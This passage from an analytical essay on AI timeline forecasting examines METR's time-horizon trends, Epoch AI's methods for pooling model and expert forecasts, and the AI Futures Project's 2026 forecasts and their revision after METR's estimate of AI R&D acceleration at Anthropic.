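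That comparison favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to how well it predicts future horizons. The S-curve has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the data they had used to fit it. They also fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms, so a score based on errors in the horizons was bound to favour the S-curve. They acknowledge all this, and describe the plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

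Measurements have since ruled out their simple curve. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) listed METR's time horizons around that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December 2025, and it put Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours soon after the paper appeared.

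The paper also has a more elaborate version, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the ability of the basic language model and one for its skill at reasoning. The reasoning curve has its inflection point in June 2026, and the forecast stays close to METR's until about July, so results from the second half of 2026 are the first that can properly test it against METR's. Those results may still be inconclusive, because the researchers say another breakthrough as large as reasoning could restart growth.

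### The measurements in late 2026

METR has long preferred the exponential. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fit the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a kind of superexponential curve. METR also thought an S-curve fit poorly, because growth showed no sign of slowing and small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

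*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, was published on November 20 and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while AI remains weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. These results count against a plateau in 2026, at least on tasks that a computer can check, but they don't show whether growth is exponential or faster.

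Measurement error is a large part of the problem. Suppose horizons double every 4.3 months under one hypothesis, while under the other the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After 17 months, the superexponential horizon would be only 1.8 times as long as the exponential one. METR says its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which spans more than three and a half doublings. Even so, the central estimate of 12 hours persuaded Cotra that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low.

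Two reanalyses suggest that the doubling time in METR's trend is more reliable than the shape of the curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The horizons changed a good deal, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An AI whose ability improved steadily would pass quickly through the easier range and then appear to slow down. A bend in METR's trend could therefore come partly from using task length as the scale.

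The trend also may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only delay each milestone, but Naam found that from June to October, OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations.

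The evidence that moved forecasters most that autumn was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their timelines after this estimate. Other forecasters cannot easily work out how far it should change their own weights, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

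The finding also makes the dispute over superexponential growth harder to settle. Hilton and the AI 2027 forecasters disagreed about how horizons would grow if AI did not speed up AI research. If AI is now speeding it up, horizons could grow faster than exponentially even if Hilton is right. Anyone using new measurements to revise the weights would first have to estimate how much of the growth is due to AI's help.

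## Combining the weighted forecasts and checking the result

After choosing weights, a forecaster still has to decide how to combine the forecasts. BMA uses a linear pool, which is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities. In its 2023 literature review, Epoch AI used a linear pool for models and a different kind of average for experts' judgements. It published enough numbers for readers to repeat the calculations.

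### Epoch's two averages

Epoch asked eight of its staff how likely each of five models was to be "essentially accurate" in its assumptions and method. It scaled each person's answers to add up to one, then averaged the scaled answers for each model. Two of the models were biological anchors and Davidson's semi-informative priors. The other three were an insights-based model, which extrapolates the rate of past discoveries in AI; a model of when computers could emulate a whole human brain; and the phase transitions model, which is based on how often the economy has shifted to a much more productive mode.

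| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance of TAI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| Insights-based | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |

Scaling the answers removes any probability assigned to all five models being wrong. Someone who gave each model a 10% chance of being accurate would get the same weights as someone who gave each 20%, even though the first person thinks there is a 50% chance that none of them is accurate.

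The linear pool of the models had a median of 2089. For five judgement-based forecasts (a survey of 738 machine learning researchers, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky), Epoch used the weighted geometric mean of odds, and the median was 2045. This method turns each probability into odds, averages the logarithms of the odds and turns the result back into a probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σₖ wₖ × log(pₖ / (1 − pₖ))

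Epoch AI explained that each model starts from different assumptions. The chance of TAI is therefore the sum, over all the models, of the probability of each model's assumptions times the chance of TAI given those assumptions. This is the BMA formula, with the staff's trust in each model used in place of its posterior probability. The experts' forecasts already took into account everything the experts knew, so Epoch followed what it called "forecasting best practices" for these forecasts.

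The two rules differ most when one forecast is close to zero. With equal weights, combining forecasts of 50% and 0.01% gives 25% under the linear pool and 1% under the geometric mean of odds. A single confident forecast can therefore pull the geometric mean close to zero. That would be a bad property when combining rival models, because the model that rules out TAI may be the wrong one.

Epoch did not derive its choice of the geometric mean of odds for experts, but one argument for it is that the result is the same whether people update on new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Suppose two people put the chance of TAI by some date at 10% and 50%, and then both see evidence that is four times as likely if TAI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 57% in either order. A linear pool with fixed equal weights gives 63% if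 they combine first and 55% if they update first. BMA avoids this inconsistency by updating the weights too. If the 10% and 50% come from models, the evidence raises the second model's weight from 50% to 66%, and the pool gives 63% in either order. Weights that measure how well calibrated people are would not normally change in this way, so the geometric mean suits those weights better.

### How much the rule and the weights matter

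Applying the average weights to the table's 2050 figures gives 29% with a linear pool and 24% with the geometric mean of odds. For the judgement-based forecasts, both rules give 57% because those forecasts are much closer together. The choice of rule therefore explains little of the 44-year gap between the two medians, which arises mainly because the experts expected TAI sooner than most of the models predicted.

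The staff's disagreement about weights matters far more than the method of aggregation. Respondent 5, who gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14, would get a linear pool of 16% by 2050, and respondent 3, who gave it 0.83, would get 41%. By 2100 their figures are 33% and 69%, so respondent 5's median falls after 2100 and respondent 3's well before. Epoch AI concluded that the result was even more sensitive to the method of aggregation than to the weights. That may be true of the far tail, where the pool's 90th percentile is the year 3022, but the opposite seems true of the figures for 2050.

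Epoch's figure for 2050 is 27%, slightly below 29%. The difference arises because Epoch fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the known points of each forecast and pooled the curves, rather than averaging the published probabilities directly. The fitting also raised the pooled chance by 2030 to 8%, as high as the highest of the five models, while averaging the table's figures gives about 6%. Karnofsky had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at more than 10%. Epoch left that point out when it fitted his curve, which gave a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch warned that the fit would miss important aspects of his beliefs.

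### Rival models and separate routes

Averaging is right for models that give competing answers to one question. Some models instead describe separate routes to TAI, any of which would be enough. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If two independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%, while their average is 30%. If the routes are dependent, that chance can range from 30%, when both succeed in exactly the same circumstances, to 60%, when they can never both succeed.

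Whole brain emulation is a separate route to TAI. Epoch AI pointed out that TAI does not require it, and suggested reading the emulation model as an upper limit on the date in case machine learning failed or was very slow. Treating emulation and biological anchors as independent routes gives a 60% chance of TAI by 2050. Averaging the two models with Epoch's weights gives 46%, slightly less than biological anchors alone, although a second route cannot make arrival less likely. The 60% is probably too high, because success in machine learning would reduce the incentive to develop emulation, and because the emulation model relied on projections of computing power that had not held up. Epoch gave emulation so little weight that this problem with averaging hardly affected its result, but a forecaster who took emulation seriously would have needed a different calculation.

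The emulation model also has parts that must all succeed: enough computing power, a funded project, good enough brain scans and sufficient neuroscience. Its simulation uses the date when the last part arrives. For separate routes, a simulation would use the earliest date. For rival models, it would pick one model at random according to the weights and use that model's date.

### Forecasts of different events

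Epoch's forecasts also did not all date the same event, which averaging requires them to do. Samotsvety forecast when a system could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts. The phase transitions model dates a change in the economy, so using it to forecast AI requires guessing whether AI would cause that change. Epoch advised taking the averages with "an extra pinch of salt" for this reason, but did not adjust the dates.

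Forecasts can assume different conditions as well as use different milestones. In 2026, the AI Futures Project discovered that its forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down. They decided to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. To compare such a forecast with an unconditional one, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, a 60% chance of a milestone without a slowdown becomes 45% if there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it.

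### Three methods that agree

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) sets out the inputs to the AI Futures Project's weighted mixture of coding uplift, revenue and the time horizon.

A simple version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's median estimates: AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast (an uplift of 2), uplift minus one doubled every five months, and an Automated Coder (AC) would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one, which is the part of the speed that AI adds, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for AC.

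The present uplift is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Responses to an internal survey at Anthropic averaged 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, a present uplift of 4 brings AC forward to September 2027, and one of 1.04 delays it to spring 2030.

The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results. The forecasters then guess how high revenue would be when AC arrives. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used a simpler version, which extrapolated revenue from about $20 billion to $100 trillion around the end of 2031, assuming it grew 4.1-fold a year. That extrapolation affected only the forecasters' final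 judgement. Revenue now has its own weight in the mixture, which makes its influence easier to inspect.

The agreement of Kokotajlo's three methods should raise his confidence less if their errors are correlated. Averaging three equally uncertain estimates cuts the standard deviation to 58% of its original value if their errors are independent, but only to 93% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

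The correlation is probably high. The three methods in the AI Futures Project's model differ in how they estimate the effective compute that AC requires, but they share the rest of the model, including projections of computing power and research labour that the team had not updated since December 2025. An error in the shared parts moves all three dates together. The forecasters also relied on one another. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time for uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his own uplift inputs. The agreement between the methods shows that the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the disputed time-horizon trend, which is an improvement on the earlier model, but it justifies much less extra confidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would.

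Kokotajlo also cited a fourth method, which compares real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario allowed 1.75 years from its publication in April 2025 to full coding automation. At 75% of that pace, full automation would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The estimated pace depends on the averaging method. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives 58% to 66% when averaging over categories of prediction, but a mean of 75% and a median of 84% over individual predictions. Those figures would put the date between spring 2027 and spring 2028. This method doesn't use the model's equations, but uplift is one of the measures it tracks, and the same group wrote the scenario.

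### Adjusting the result afterwards

All three authors changed the mixture's output before publishing a final date for AC.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier and narrowed it slightly. Lifland moved his later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. In a reply to a reader at the AI Futures Project, one of the authors guessed that the largest difference between their final views, apart from the model's parameters, was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that coding agents were on course to reach AC in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt that it would take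 longer.

Lifland had made a larger adjustment in April 2025. His two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive had medians of 2027 and 2028, yet his final median was 2030. No weighting of the two models could have produced that date, because each gave the event at least a 50% chance by 2028, and so would any weighted average. In BMA terms, he must have put some weight on an unlisted model with later dates.

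A physicist who writes as titotal criticised the 2025 model for lacking a strong conceptual justification and a test against existing data. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters answered that they had never told people to trust the model completely and that they also used other evidence. That is a fair defence of the final forecast, but because the forecast also depends on that other evidence, a reader who finds an error in the model can't work out how far the final date should move.

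Halstead published adjusted probabilities for several dates, so readers can infer more about what a model missing from his average would have to predict. He lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If the first cut represents a weight of one seventh on an unlisted model that rules out AC before 2030, that model must give AC roughly a 20% chance by 2035. It must also give AC at least a 30% chance by 2050 for his overall figure to reach 90% by then. His adjustment therefore allows for delay and can't be read as a one-in-seven chance that AC never arrives.

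### The November revision

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. His three methods had agreed closely with one another, but that agreement did not reveal that the forecast could be so far off.

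To revise the forecast, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This is close to a Bayesian update in which futures that fit the evidence keep their weight and the others drop to zero. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulated futures matched, so the new forecast depends on simulations that the model's authors had thought unlikely. They also suspected that the model was wrong, and filtering its runs cannot correct that.

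They therefore added five simpler methods. Most gave dates in the second half of 2027, and the latest was mid-2028. All the authors concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In August, Lifland had thought that his adjusted 2025 forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's December 2028, but by November he expected a more advanced system before either date.

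The new methods also share inputs. Several rely on self-reported speedups, on Anthropic's figures for automation or on METR's estimate for the company. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that self-reported speedups are much too high. In informal polls, Anthropic staff put theirs at up to 12-fold. Tadepalli calculates that if the speedup were even sevenfold, Anthropic would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which he converts to a speedup of about 1.3-fold. OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with the older GPT-5.2, so this figure leaves out the help that researchers already got from the older model. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is so wide that agreement among methods that use self-reports is not reassuring.

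Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks people should have made much of this update months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace.
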